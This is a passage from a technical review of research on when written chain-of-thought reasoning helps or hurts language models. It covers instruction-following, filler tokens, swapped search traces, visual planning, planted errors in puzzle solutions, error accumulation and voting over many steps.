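c + (b − c)ρ²ᴺ

where b is the squared error at the start, ρ is 1 − γα, and c is the level at which corrections and new random errors balance. For ρ between 0 and 1, the squared error moves steadily from b towards c and never turns round. More steps either always help or always hurt, depending on whether the model starts above or below c. Whether long reasoning eventually does damage is a question for experiments.

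Three remedies each raised o3's average when used alone. A template for listing the pieces, proposing a rule and checking it raised the average to 22.3%, and a limit of 1,000 tokens raised it to 30.1%. A sample of reflective reasoning in plain prose, which avoided calculation and included the phrase "no need for math here", raised it to 45.1%. The sample may have given hints about what to look for, since it mentioned pieces moving diagonally. Even so, o3 improved most with an example of reasoning in ordinary language instead of arithmetic, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary language was the problem.

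### Instructions in plain view

Written reasoning can also make models break rules stated in the prompt. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 541 prompts with simple requirements, such as using no commas or writing at least 400 words. Thirteen of the models met fewer requirements when they had to reason first.

The drop with written reasoning varied greatly between models. Llama 3 8B, a small model, fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 86.5% to 79.5%. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely changed, from 90.6% to 90.2%, and its built-in thinking mode also scored 90.2%. On a second test with more complicated instructions, every model did worse with written reasoning, though several lost less than a percentage point.

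Li and colleagues read through the cases in which reasoning changed the result. Models that reasoned were better at producing valid data formats or using the letter q exactly six times. They did worse when their reasoning focused on planning the content and neglected a word limit, or when they added a helpful explanation to an answer that was supposed to contain only a quotation. Most of these failures are lapses in attention to the instructions, and models can often meet such requirements by answering directly, without written reasoning.

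The researchers think the failures occur because reasoning draws attention away from the instructions. They measured the model's attention to the words stating each requirement while it wrote its final answer. Attention was usually lower after written reasoning, and it fell further when the answer got worse. Some of the fall is unavoidable, because attention weights add up to one and a longer text leaves less for each earlier word. But the length of the reasoning had no meaningful relationship with accuracy, so this effect alone cannot explain the failures.

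One remedy was to train a separate program to predict when reasoning would help, and to use reasoning only then. This brought Llama 3 8B back up to 69.7%, still below its score without reasoning. Another was to have the model review its reasoning and answer, and revise them if necessary. This additional writing raised Qwen2.5-7B from 57.7% to 74.3%, above the 63.6% it scored without reasoning, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 92.1%. However, the review lowered the smallest models' scores, and it lowered most models' scores on the more complicated instructions.

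### Results from 2026

Studies from 2026 still find that written reasoning can lower performance, but less consistently. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models on operations with individual characters, such as recognising palindromes. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 89.9% with thinking off and 81.9% with it on. Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way. The study suggests that reasoning adds variation in format, which does more harm than good on tasks the model can already do.

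*BrainBench* (2026) found mixed effects on commonsense questions. Extended thinking helped models interpret what a speaker meant, but on some trick questions about wording or physics it led them to replace a correct first answer with a wrong one. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, models relied on sources with dubious numbers about as much as on sources with plausible ones, and turning on thinking neither caused nor fixed this error.

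Other studies vary the length of reasoning instead of switching it off. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), accuracy often rises with length and then falls. Some of this evidence is only correlational. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a finding that wrong answers used 225% more tokens, but hard questions probably cause both long reasoning and wrong answers. Limiting the length directly is a better test. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) did this on questions about what other people believe, and the limit reduced failures. Researchers disagree about the cause. *The Deterministic Horizon* attributes the damage to limited attention capacity, while earlier work that it discusses attributes it to errors that accumulate from step to step.

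None of these studies repeats the grammar or vehicle experiments, so it is unclear whether the largest drops would still appear in current models. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) does build on the grammar result by testing whether reasoning might also disrupt the unstated associations behind social bias. It reports that bias falls in some cases, so the same interference could be useful there.

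### Stated and unstated rules

The biggest losses are mostly in tasks where the model has to infer something unstated. GPT-4o lost 23 points on the grammars and needed four times as many passes to learn the vehicles. In Sprague and colleagues' comparisons, which mostly involve applying known rules, writing out the reasoning produced large gains. The contrast also appears within Liu and colleagues' study, where one task had models judge whether two statements contradicted each other, as "if A then always B" and "A, but not B" do. People get worse at this after trying to explain how both statements could be true. On one set of questions, writing out its reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.2%, close to guessing, to 93.9%, although Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro each lost a few points.

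The division has exceptions. Formatting instructions and palindromes have stated rules, yet writing out their reasoning hurt some models on both. The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without stated rules, but GPT-6 Astra did better on them at maximum reasoning effort than with none. It could test its guesses about the rules by making moves, which a model reading a finished chess record cannot do.

A better predictor of whether written reasoning helps may be whether the answer depends on intermediate results. A model can compare a string with 15 examples, or leave out commas, in a single pass, so written steps add little and may introduce a bad theory or a distraction. Tracking a long series of moves takes more than one pass. Most rule-bound tasks, including hard Sudokus and proofs, also depend on intermediate results, and the evidence that written reasoning harms models on them is weak.

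When written reasoning lowers accuracy, a shortage of computation cannot be the reason, because the model runs more forward passes when it writes out its steps than when it doesn't. The remaining possible causes are the ideas in the text, its length, and the use of natural language. The successful remedies suggest that the problem lies in the ideas and how the model checked them, since o3 and Qwen2.5-7B regained accuracy while still reasoning in words.

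## Experiments that replace words with another medium

Turning off written reasoning removes both the words and much of the computation. A closer test of whether language causes the errors keeps the intermediate steps but changes their medium. Researchers have tried dots, search records, symbols, program traces and pictures. On puzzles that text can fully describe, these replacements have mostly saved tokens or training time without removing errors. Pictures have clearly helped on tasks involving folded paper and stacked cubes.

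Few of these studies change only the medium. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, separates three things that tend to change together: the meaning of the visible text, how the hidden states change during reasoning, and the amount of step-by-step computation. Wang thinks the evidence so far favours hidden states as the main place where models reason, but treats this as a working assumption that better-controlled experiments could overturn.

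### One Sudoku step in three media

In the four-by-four Sudoku from earlier, the last column holds 4, 3 and 1, so the last cell of the second row must be 2. A model could record this as a sentence, in symbols, or by drawing the grid again with the 2 filled in. For the first two, the table counts each word, letter, digit and mark as one token, which only approximates real tokenisers. *Visual Planning* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used an image model that turns each picture into 256 tokens, so the table's last row uses that figure.

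| Medium | The step | Tokens | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | The last column already holds 4, 3 and 1, so the last cell of row two must be 2. | 22 | Whether the reason supports the move, for a human reader | Anything by program, since the same step has many wordings |
| Symbols | c4: 431 > r2c4=2 | 13 | The move and the reason, by program | Anything, for a reader who doesn't know the notation |
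| Picture | The whole grid, with the 2 added | 256 | Whether the grid still obeys the rules | Why the 2 went there |

All three media record the same deduction, so a misread column would lead to the same wrong digit in each. A new medium helps only if it makes such mistakes rarer or easier to catch. The picture also requires more computation than the sentence, taking more than ten times as many passes.

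### Dots in place of words

Filler tokens give a model the extra passes of written reasoning without the meaning. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small four-layer transformer to determine whether any three entries in a list sum to zero. Each entry is a row of digits, and each digit position is added separately, keeping only the last digit of the result. The entries 27, 41 and 42 sum to zero because 2 + 4 + 4 and 7 + 1 + 2 both equal 10. The model reached 100% accuracy when it wrote a row of dots before its answer. Without the dots it failed, even after five times as much training.

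The dots worked because the problem splits into parts that a model can do at the same time. The hidden state at one dot can hold the sum of one pair of entries, and the next layer can look for a third entry that completes it. The model learned to use dots this way only when its training also included written steps that could be done in parallel, rather than steps that each depended on the one before. Pfau and colleagues also cite earlier tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler.

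Some much larger models now benefit from filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put dots, consecutive numbers or the alphabet between a question and the space for its answer. One task used small systems of equations. For example, if ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, then 3da − 79 is 164. The table gives accuracy without and with filler.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
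|---|---|---|
| Adding two facts, such as two atomic numbers | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
| Last letter of a name that the model must first work out | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

Scrambled numbers or letters helped less than ordered ones, and filler placed before the question did not help. A third large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained a little on the letter task and nothing on addition. The models that gained were using the dots to compute. When Brauer and colleagues copied what DeepSeek V3 had stored at 100 dots for one question into another question, the model gave the first question's answer 13% of the time.

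Part of the benefit of written reasoning therefore comes from extra passes, whatever the tokens mean, and a longer medium can beat a shorter one for that reason alone. But the mathematical results imply that dots can't replace written steps in general. In the equations, the intermediate values appeared over the dots in the same order of layers as when the model answered immediately. The computation looked more like a single pass spread over many positions than a written derivation. These questions need only a few dependent steps, far fewer than a hard Sudoku or a long proof.

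### Search records from the wrong maze

Genuine reasoning steps that belong to a different problem are a less obvious kind of filler. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained transformers of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes of 30 by 30 cells. The intermediate steps came from A*, a standard search method that estimates the length of a route through each cell as

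f = g + h

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the distance to the goal, counted in rows and columns as if there were no walls. A* always explores next from the cell with the lowest f. Suppose the goal is at column 9, row 6, and the search reaches column 4, row 2 in six steps. Then h is 5 + 4 = 9 and f is 15. The search record notes the cell as "create 4 2 c6 c9", and as "close 4 2 c6 c9" when the search goes on to explore from it.

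One model trained on 500,000 mazes, each with its correct search record and path. A second trained on the same mazes and paths, but with each search record taken from a different maze. A third trained on mazes and paths without search records. None of the training mazes had loops. The table shows how often each model found a valid path in new mazes.

| Training material | Same kind of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Caves with loops |
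|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct records and paths | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Swapped records and paths | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |

The model with swapped records wrote a useless search every time and still did about as well as the one with correct records. Reinforcement learning then raised its score to 99.5% on the same kind of maze, compared with 89.6% for the model with correct records. When Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the comparison with models trained on a type of maze that allows loops, the model with swapped records scored 89.1% and the one with correct records scored 56.2%.

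Swapping only a few of the records made a model worse, and accuracy recovered as the share of swapped records approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency matters more than correctness in intermediate tokens. Alternatively, a model trained on entirely swapped records may learn to ignore their content and use the extra passes to process the maze, as models do with dots. Training another model on equally long rows of dots would help distinguish the two explanations. Either way, the result should not carry over to every task. Steps that hold no information about the problem face the same theoretical limit as dots, so a model could not use them to track an arbitrarily long series of cup shuffles.

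The models with correct records provide more direct evidence on the language hypothesis, because they used an exact notation without sentences and still broke rules. In a separate test, a model trained on 50,000 mazes solved 67.8% of new mazes whose search records were about as long as those in training, 35.0% of those with somewhat longer records and 16.2% of those with the longest. Among its correct answers, the share with a valid search record fell from 87.9% to 51.8%. Typical faults include exploring a wall and closing a cell that the search never listed. Natural language cannot have caused these errors, although writing one token at a time might have.

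### Symbols, code and invented languages

Prose may be a poor medium for logic problems. *Learning to Reason via Mixture-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning* (2025) reports that models reasoning in prose often miss a branch of the argument or wrongly infer "if B then A" from "if A then B". Its remedy is to train one model to reason in prose, in code and in truth tables, which list every combination of true and false. A truth table reveals the faulty inference in the row where A is false and B is true, because "if A then B" holds there and "if B then A" does not.

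A complete truth table cannot miss a case, but three statements need 8 rows and twenty need more than a million, so the model has to discard rows as it goes. Some of the table's advantage comes from listing the cases, which a model could also do in sentences, at greater length.

Language models have not consistently done better with formal notation than with prose. *Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared prose with Python and two notations for logic and constraints on 66 sets of tasks. Most models did best in prose, even though outside programs executed the formal versions. The formal versions trailed prose most on the hardest tasks, and only QwQ-32B performed well in every format.

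Jiang and colleagues suspect that models have seen too little formal notation. One result supports this: a seven-billion-parameter model gained 28.1 points in the constraint notation after training on examples written in it. A comparison that uses an ordinary pretrained model is therefore biased towards prose, so a poor score for symbols doesn't prove that they are a worse medium.

Models can also be trained on step-by-step records of running programs, but researchers disagree about whether to leave the records as code. *Chain of Execution Supervision Promotes General Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on such records. The model scored 10.8% on Zebra Logic, a set of puzzles in which the solver uses clues to work out who has what. This score is low, though higher than the scores from the other training materials tested, which differed in content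 as well as format. *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning* (2025) instead translates the records into prose before training. The stated reason, which is not a measured result, is that the raw format might stop a model from generalising.

Other projects have models reason in a new language. *ORION* (2025) trained models on 40,000 mathematics problems worked out in "Mentalese", a compact notation named after the supposed inner language of human thought. Their reasoning became more than ten times shorter, with minimal loss of accuracy. In *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026), several models invented symbolic shorthands, shared them and kept the ones that worked. They used between a sixth and a third as many tokens as in ordinary written reasoning, at about the same accuracy.

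These large savings show that models do not need full sentences, but they are much weaker evidence that sentences cause mistakes. Under LeCun's formula, with an error rate of 0.1% per token, a 1,000-token solution would succeed 37% of the time and a 100-token solution 90% of the time. A tenfold cut should therefore have raised accuracy sharply, but *ORION* reports a slight loss. The most likely reason is that errors come from the steps of the argument, which both versions share, rather than from the words around them. However, the shorter version also gets fewer forward passes, which could hide a modest benefit from the notation.

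*The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026) makes the stronger claim that cooperating artificial agents lose efficiency when they have to use a language-like code instead of signals they developed themselves. The claim is about coordination between agents, so it has little bearing on whether a language model solving a puzzle alone would break fewer rules if it reasoned without words.

### Planning in pictures

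Xu and colleagues used a planner trained only on images and video, without any language. It solves a puzzle by generating a picture of the board after each move. They compared it with Qwen2.5-VL, a model of the same size that takes an image of the board and writes the moves as text. The puzzles included FrozenLake, where the player crosses a grid without stepping into a hole, and MiniBehavior, where the player fetches a printer and puts it on a table. A plan counts as correct only if no shorter plan would solve the puzzle.

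| Medium and training | FrozenLake | Maze | MiniBehavior | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, supervised | 68.6% | 60.9% | 31.3% | 53.6% |
| Pictures, supervised | 75.4% | 59.0% | 33.8% | 56.1% |
| Pictures, reinforcement learning | 91.6% | 74.5% | 75.8% | 80.6% |

The main reported gain of 27 points compares the bottom row of the table with the top row. When both planners had supervised training, the gap was 2.5 points, though they still started from different base models. On FrozenLake, a text planner that first listed the positions of the holes scored 74.4%, only a point lower than the planner that used pictures.

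Reinforcement learning produced the rest of the gain, but Xu and colleagues did not apply it equally to the picture and text planners. They used it on the text planner only for FrozenLake, where the model reached 54.4% or 60.1%, depending on the reward. The picture planner received a reward for each move, while the text planner received one for its whole plan. The picture planner also had an extra stage of practice on random moves. This practice alone cannot explain its success, because it lowered the scores of a picture planner that then received supervised training. The picture planner also used more computation, since six moves take 1,536 tokens in pictures and only a handful in text.

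Reinforcement learning can greatly improve text planners when the training suits them. In *Revisiting the Necessity of Lengthy Chain-of-Thought in Vision-centric Reasoning Generalization*, Du, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave the same Qwen model supervised training before reinforcement learning and had it write only a list of moves. Its success rate on four-by-four FrozenLake boards rose from 20.0% to 90.3%. The picture planner in *Visual Planning* scored 95.6% on boards of that size under a stricter test that required a shortest route.

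The main experiment by Du and colleagues is a better test of the medium because it used one base model throughout. They prepared 8,000 worked maze solutions in each format. In one, the model described its route in words such as "north" and "east". In another, it gave the coordinates of each cell. In a third, it also called a function that drew its route so far on the maze and showed it the result. They then trained every version with reinforcement learning on the same kind of mazes.

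All three versions reached 100% on the training mazes. The drawing version needed about half as many training steps as the verbal one, but its final accuracy on larger, unseen mazes was no higher. A fourth version, which wrote only the sequence of cells in the path, got the best results and also did better than the drawing version on ten-by-ten mazes, so this task required neither verbal explanation nor pictures. *Scaffolding Minds* (2026) suggests that drawing is also unnecessary in FrozenLake, where visual steps kept in hidden states beat a supervised baseline by 23.0 points.

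Misreading the board probably explains some of the text planners' mistakes in *Visual Planning*. When the model described the layout as coordinates, 25.7% of its descriptions were wrong.

Pictures have a more convincing advantage on tasks about shape. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models*, trained one base model, BAGEL, to solve the same problems with or without drawing intermediate pictures. In two of the tasks, they compared the pictures with intermediate steps that recorded the same information in text. In the first, the model must work out the pattern of holes in a sheet of paper that has been folded up to four times, punched and unfolded. In the second, it is given three views of a stack of coloured cubes and must answer a question about a fourth.

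Pictures gave higher accuracy on both the paper and cube tasks. On the paper task, the text version needed more than four times as many training examples to match the picture version. On the cube task, the text version almost never recorded the shape of the missing view correctly when the stacks were large, while the picture version drew it correctly more than half the time. Pictures also helped the model track a bouncing ball and rearrange objects in a scene. But for those tasks Wu and colleagues did not train a version that wrote out each state in text, so the gain could come from recording the states in any form, rather than from using pictures.

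Drawing brought no notable benefit in mazes or in Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes. A bound proved by Wu and colleagues helps explain this. Recording a problem's state can reduce uncertainty about the next step by no more than the information the record holds about the state or the information the next step requires, whichever is smaller. Specifying a position in a five-by-five maze takes less than 5 bits, and the text "column 3, row 2" is enough to do it. The model may not need even that much text. When the researchers hid every coordinate in its reasoning, they could still read the position from the model's hidden states with near-perfect accuracy.

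The folding and cube results are the best evidence in this group that text can be the wrong medium for a task with exact rules. But the text versions recorded each state as a grid of symbols rather than in sentences, so the results don't show that the problem is specific to natural language. Wu and colleagues think familiarity explains much of the gap between the picture and text versions, since the internet has plenty of videos of people folding paper and few written accounts of where each hole ends up. If so, more practice in text should help. Reinforcement learning did improve the text versions, but it also improved the picture versions, and the gap remained.

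## Experiments that tamper with the written steps

To learn which mistakes in a model's reasoning lead to wrong answers, researchers plant mistakes in the written steps, or cut or rewrite steps, and see whether the answer changes. Comparing words with symbols or pictures can't show this. A bad start and a record full of earlier mistakes both clearly reduce accuracy. But models can often repair a faulty step, and their answers don't always depend closely on the steps they write.

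### Errors planted in puzzle solutions

Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026), in *TopoBench*, tested nine language models on 900 puzzles from six families, with 50 per family at each of three difficulty levels. Most of the rules concern the grid as a whole. The table includes the scores of GPT-5 Mini, which did best overall.

| Puzzle | What the player must do | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
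| Flow Free | Join matching dots with paths that fill the grid and never cross | 66% | 2% |
| Bridges | Link numbered islands into one network, with the stated number of bridges at each | 90% | 44% |
| Loopy | Draw one closed loop that uses the stated number of edges of each cell | 32% | 0% |
| Galaxies | Divide the grid into regions that look the same after half a turn | 58% | 0% |
| Undead | Place monsters so that the number visible from each edge, including in mirrors, matches the clues | 88% | 52% |
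| Pattern | Fill in cells so that the runs in each row and column match the clues | 92% | 44% |

The models received each puzzle as a grid of typed characters, with the rules and one solved example. They could write up to 100,000 tokens but could not run code. On average across the six families, GPT-5 Mini solved 24% of the hard puzzles and DeepSeek V3.2 solved 10%. An early version of Mercury, the language model that refines a whole draft at once, solved only 7% of the easy ones. Newer models would probably score higher, but the experiments on why the models failed are still useful.

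A small Bridges puzzle illustrates two of the errors the researchers studied. In the puzzle, bridges run horizontally or vertically, and at most two can connect any pair of islands.

```
1 . 3
. . .
1 . 3
```

Joining the two 1s is a mistake, though it looks sensible because it gives each of them the bridge it needs. The upper 3 can then connect only to the lower 3, and two bridges are not enough. Premature commitment here means continuing to work from that first bridge, and forgetting a constraint means drawing two bridges from a 1.

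Maniparambil and colleagues collected 750 written solutions by DeepSeek V3.2, from every puzzle family except Loopy, and had GPT-5 Mini label the errors. To measure the damage from four of these error types, they gave DeepSeek V3.2 roughly the first 15% of a correct solution, either unchanged or with an error planted in it, and had the model continue from there. They used 300 Bridges puzzles and 300 Undead puzzles for each error type. With the unchanged opening, the model solved 66.2% of the Bridges puzzles and 44.7% of the Undead puzzles.

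| Error | Share of 455 failed solutions | Effect on Bridges, in points | Effect on Undead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature commitment | 32% | −20.8 | −11.3 |
| Forgotten constraint | 4% | −10.6 | −11.3 |
| Losing track of the board | 18% | −7.8 | −11.7 |
| Repeating the same reasoning | 33% | −4.0 | −5.7 |

Forgotten constraints were rare but very harmful. When the researchers planted an illegal move, the list of moves still matched the picture of the grid, so the model could find the error only by checking the rules. When they altered only the grid, the model could compare it with the list of moves, which may be why this error did less harm on Bridges.

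Neither effect of repetition is statistically reliable, and Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that repeating an argument is a side effect of searching for a solution. That conclusion is safer for Bridges than for Undead, where random material of the same length lowered accuracy by a statistically reliable 9 points. The most common label, giving up, applied to 76% of failed solutions. Giving up was probably a result of failure rather than a cause, because the model never gave up until it had written roughly 22,000 tokens.

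To induce a premature commitment, the researchers replaced the whole opening with a wrong path that did not yet break an obvious rule. This did not reduce accuracy on easy Bridges puzzles, but accuracy fell from 82% to 43% on medium ones and from 32% to 8% on hard ones. Losing the correct opening cannot explain the fall, because the model solved 88% of medium puzzles and 40% of hard ones in a separate test with no opening.

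This is some of the best evidence for the no-revision reading of the language hypothesis, since the model often failed to abandon a bad start. But the instructions presented that start as progress to build on, so the model may have relied on it more than it would on its own work. The planted errors were also moves and grids rather than sentences.

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) reports a similar pattern in tasks where every action has a predictable result. Models that chose one step at a time rarely recovered from an early mistake, and tracking several candidate sequences at once did not solve the problem. Models recovered much more consistently when they looked ahead to where each choice would lead. A system can look ahead in this way in natural language or any other medium.

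### Reading the grid

Some of the failures in *TopoBench* began before the model started reasoning, because a tokeniser that merges neighbouring characters can turn rows of equal length into different numbers of tokens. Maniparambil and colleagues rewrote the puzzles as integers separated by commas, which keeps the cells aligned. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the three difficulty levels.

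| Model | Bridges | Galaxies | Undead | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +17.3 | +28.0 | −26.0 | −8.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +37.3 | +32.0 | −6.0 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | +12.0 | +15.3 | −8.7 | −22.0 |

Gemini 3 Flash solved 58.0% of the Bridges puzzles in one format and 95.3% of the same puzzles in another, so misreading the grid must have caused most of its failures on Bridges. No format was best for everything, and adding a picture of the puzzle did not reliably help.

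The researchers then gave DeepSeek V3.2 an outside program that tracked the board on 50 hard Bridges puzzles. The program rejected illegal moves but never suggested moves.

| Help available | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Making moves and seeing the grid redrawn | 26% |
| Making moves and seeing how many bridges each island still needed | 46% |
| All of these, plus lists of legal moves and connected islands | 50% |

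The redrawn grid contained everything the model needed to work out the missing bridges, but it did worse with the grid than with no help. It did better when the program stated the constraints directly. The model's written reasoning suggests why. It usually began by turning the grid into equations and then worked on those without drawing the grid again. For the small puzzle above, let T, L, R and B be the numbers of bridges along the top, left, right and bottom. The equations are

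T + L = 1, T + R = 3, L + B = 1, R + B = 3

Since R can be at most 2, T must be at least 1, so T is 1 and L is 0. The rest follows easily. Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is extracting the constraints from the grid, more than reasoning about them.

The formatting results support this conclusion better than the tool results do. A ten-point gain on 50 puzzles is only five puzzles and could be chance, though the full set of tools also raised accuracy on medium puzzles from 80% to 92%. The program updated the constraints after every move and flagged islands with too many bridges, so it did some of the tracking and checking as well as the reading. Even with this help, the model failed on half of the hard puzzles.

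Changing the instructions did little to help. The researchers tried nine changes, including telling the model to backtrack, telling it to plan, and showing it examples of recovering from a mistake. The best raised accuracy on a mixture of medium and hard puzzles from 60% to 61%. Telling the model to check its answer lowered its score on the hard puzzles from 40% to 24%. Accuracy was 59% with a worked example containing only moves and grids and 57% with one that had explanations in words, so there is little sign that the words in the examples mattered.

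### Carrying out a plan supplied in advance

A model that fails a long puzzle may have chosen a bad plan or carried out a good one badly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) removed the need to plan. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" is 14 and "chair" is −30, the total after those two words is −16.

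The models first had to reply with only the total. All except the smallest almost always got the first turn right, but they soon began making mistakes. By turn 15, the best model, Qwen3 32B, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs. The chance of a mistake rose from turn to turn, whereas LeCun's formula assumes a constant error rate.

Either the growing length of the text or the mistakes already in it could have caused this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more mistakes they inserted, the more new ones the models made. Some models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when the record was correct but got worse when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to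 continue text plausibly will tend to continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes.

This is direct evidence that a model's written output can cause later errors. But the harmful text was a column of wrong numbers, not verbal reasoning, and reasoning models did not show the effect. With thinking turned on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether all the earlier answers were wrong or all were right.

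Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations: reinforcement learning rewards correct answers instead of plausible continuations, and the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model considers each turn afresh. Writing out steps was not enough on its own, because ordinary models prompted to do so still showed self-conditioning. Deleting older turns helped ordinary models, but this works only when a task doesn't depend on those turns. Asking models to check their earlier totals had mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes while checking.

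In another test, Sinha and colleagues gave the models a whole list of words at once and looked for the longest list each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models could not handle more than six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Addition can in theory be done in parallel, so the researchers repeated the test with a type of multiplication that probably cannot. The models failed to combine even two items without written reasoning, which again helped substantially.

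How much a model must do in each turn also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) used a counter that went up by one each turn, which the model wrote down and read back. The counter stayed accurate in a task of this kind where the running total had failed, although inserting blocks of text into the record disturbed it. In an earlier study that the paper discusses, models lost track of the number of the current round, which they were not writing down, so writing the number down seems to have kept the counter accurate here.

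### A million moves without a mistake

If mistakes in the record cause more mistakes, one remedy is to keep the record short and correct each step before going on. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Reasoning models in Apple's tests had done well on the puzzle only up to five or six disks. Meyerson and Paolo's team used 20 disks, and their system, MAKER, made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

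MAKER makes a separate request to a language model for every move. Each request contains the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but none of the earlier history. The model writes the next move and the resulting position, and a program includes both in the next request. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, which is fairly small and not a reasoning model.

The system asks the model for each move repeatedly until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. It would accept A after the replies A, A, A, or after A, A, B, A, A. It also discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such replies often come from a model whose reasoning has gone wrong. Roughly 10% of replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones.

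Suppose that each vote is correct with probability p, that there is only one competing wrong answer, and that the winner needs a lead of k votes. The probability that the vote picks the right move is then

P(step correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With an error rate of one in a thousand, a small increase in the required lead makes an enormous difference.

| Required lead | Chance of accepting a wrong move | Chance of completing all the moves |
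|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | About 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The formula assumes that errors are independent. If the model makes the same mistake every time it sees a certain position, voting will not help. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 positions, no position produced an error both times. A few positions in the full run were harder, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

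Voting helped very little in the experiments by Sinha and colleagues. The voting model could still see the earlier turns, including any mistakes, which may have pushed several votes towards the same wrong answer. In MAKER, each vote depended only on the current position.

The model still produced every move as text, one token at a time, and no errors accumulated. This is strong evidence against the claim that writing out steps in tokens makes failure inevitable on long tasks. The model's architecture stayed the same, and the improvement came from splitting up the work, discarding suspicious replies and voting.

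The researchers supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step, so the result does not show that GPT-4.1 mini could solve such a puzzle alone. In this puzzle, the strategy also determines the correct move from the current position, which is often not the case in Sudoku. If most votes in the earlier four-by-four grid went to the wrong 3, voting would confirm the mistake. Meyerson and colleagues accept that their method needs steps small enough for the right answer to be more likely than any wrong one, and they leave open how many important problems can be divided into such steps.

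### Whether the answer depends on the text

The premise of these experiments is that the written steps help determine the model's answer. A model might instead compute the answer in its hidden states and write an explanation that has little influence on it. In that case, changing the explanation should have little effect on the answer.

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took correct reasoning by nine reasoning models on problems in mathematics, science and logic. They stopped it at five points and altered it in one of seven ways, such as scrambling a step with random characters, replacing it with a paragraph from Wikipedia, or adding a false mathematical fact. Each model then continued from its own altered text eight times, and the researchers checked whether most of the continuations reached the right answer.

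The models nearly always recovered, though the smallest did so less often. In a typical response to a passage about the American Civil War, the model began with "Wait, hold on" and returned to the problem about a two-digit number. Normally about 15% of the sentences in the models' reasoning expressed doubt. That share rose sharply after most of the alterations and returned to normal within about five sentences. Recovering from Wikipedia text lengthened the reasoning by 53% to 665%, depending on the model.

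Rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning caused the most consistent harm. The reworded text was more confident, with only about 7% of its sentences expressing doubt, and the models continued in the same style. Several of them then wrote about 60% less and made more mistakes. The rewording did harm because it removed phrases that prompt a model to check its work. Adding the word "Wait" after some of the other alterations improved recovery on logic problems, usually by a few points and once by more than 20.

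This result is compatible with *TopoBench*, where planted errors did lasting damage, because the tests differed. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all the models had already solved, and most of their alterations affected a single step. *TopoBench* replaced the entire opening with a wrong path and included puzzles near the limit of the model's ability. On its easy Bridges puzzles, the wrong path did no harm either.

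A model that recovers from an altered step may still be relying on the text. If it writes "Wait" after a false statement, it has evidently read that statement. It may also recover by using the same information from elsewhere in the text. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that altering any single step rarely had a meaningful effect, and attributes this to redundancy in the reasoning. Some steps seem to matter more than others. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), replacing one category of step with text from another problem changed accuracy by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Replacing neighbouring or randomly chosen steps lowered it by about 2 points.

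*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) tested how firmly written reasoning commits a model to an answer. The researchers kept the first 75% of a model's reasoning, deleted the rest and had the model finish again, using five models and four sets of difficult science and mathematics problems. If each step committed the model to its answer, the second answer should nearly always have matched the first.

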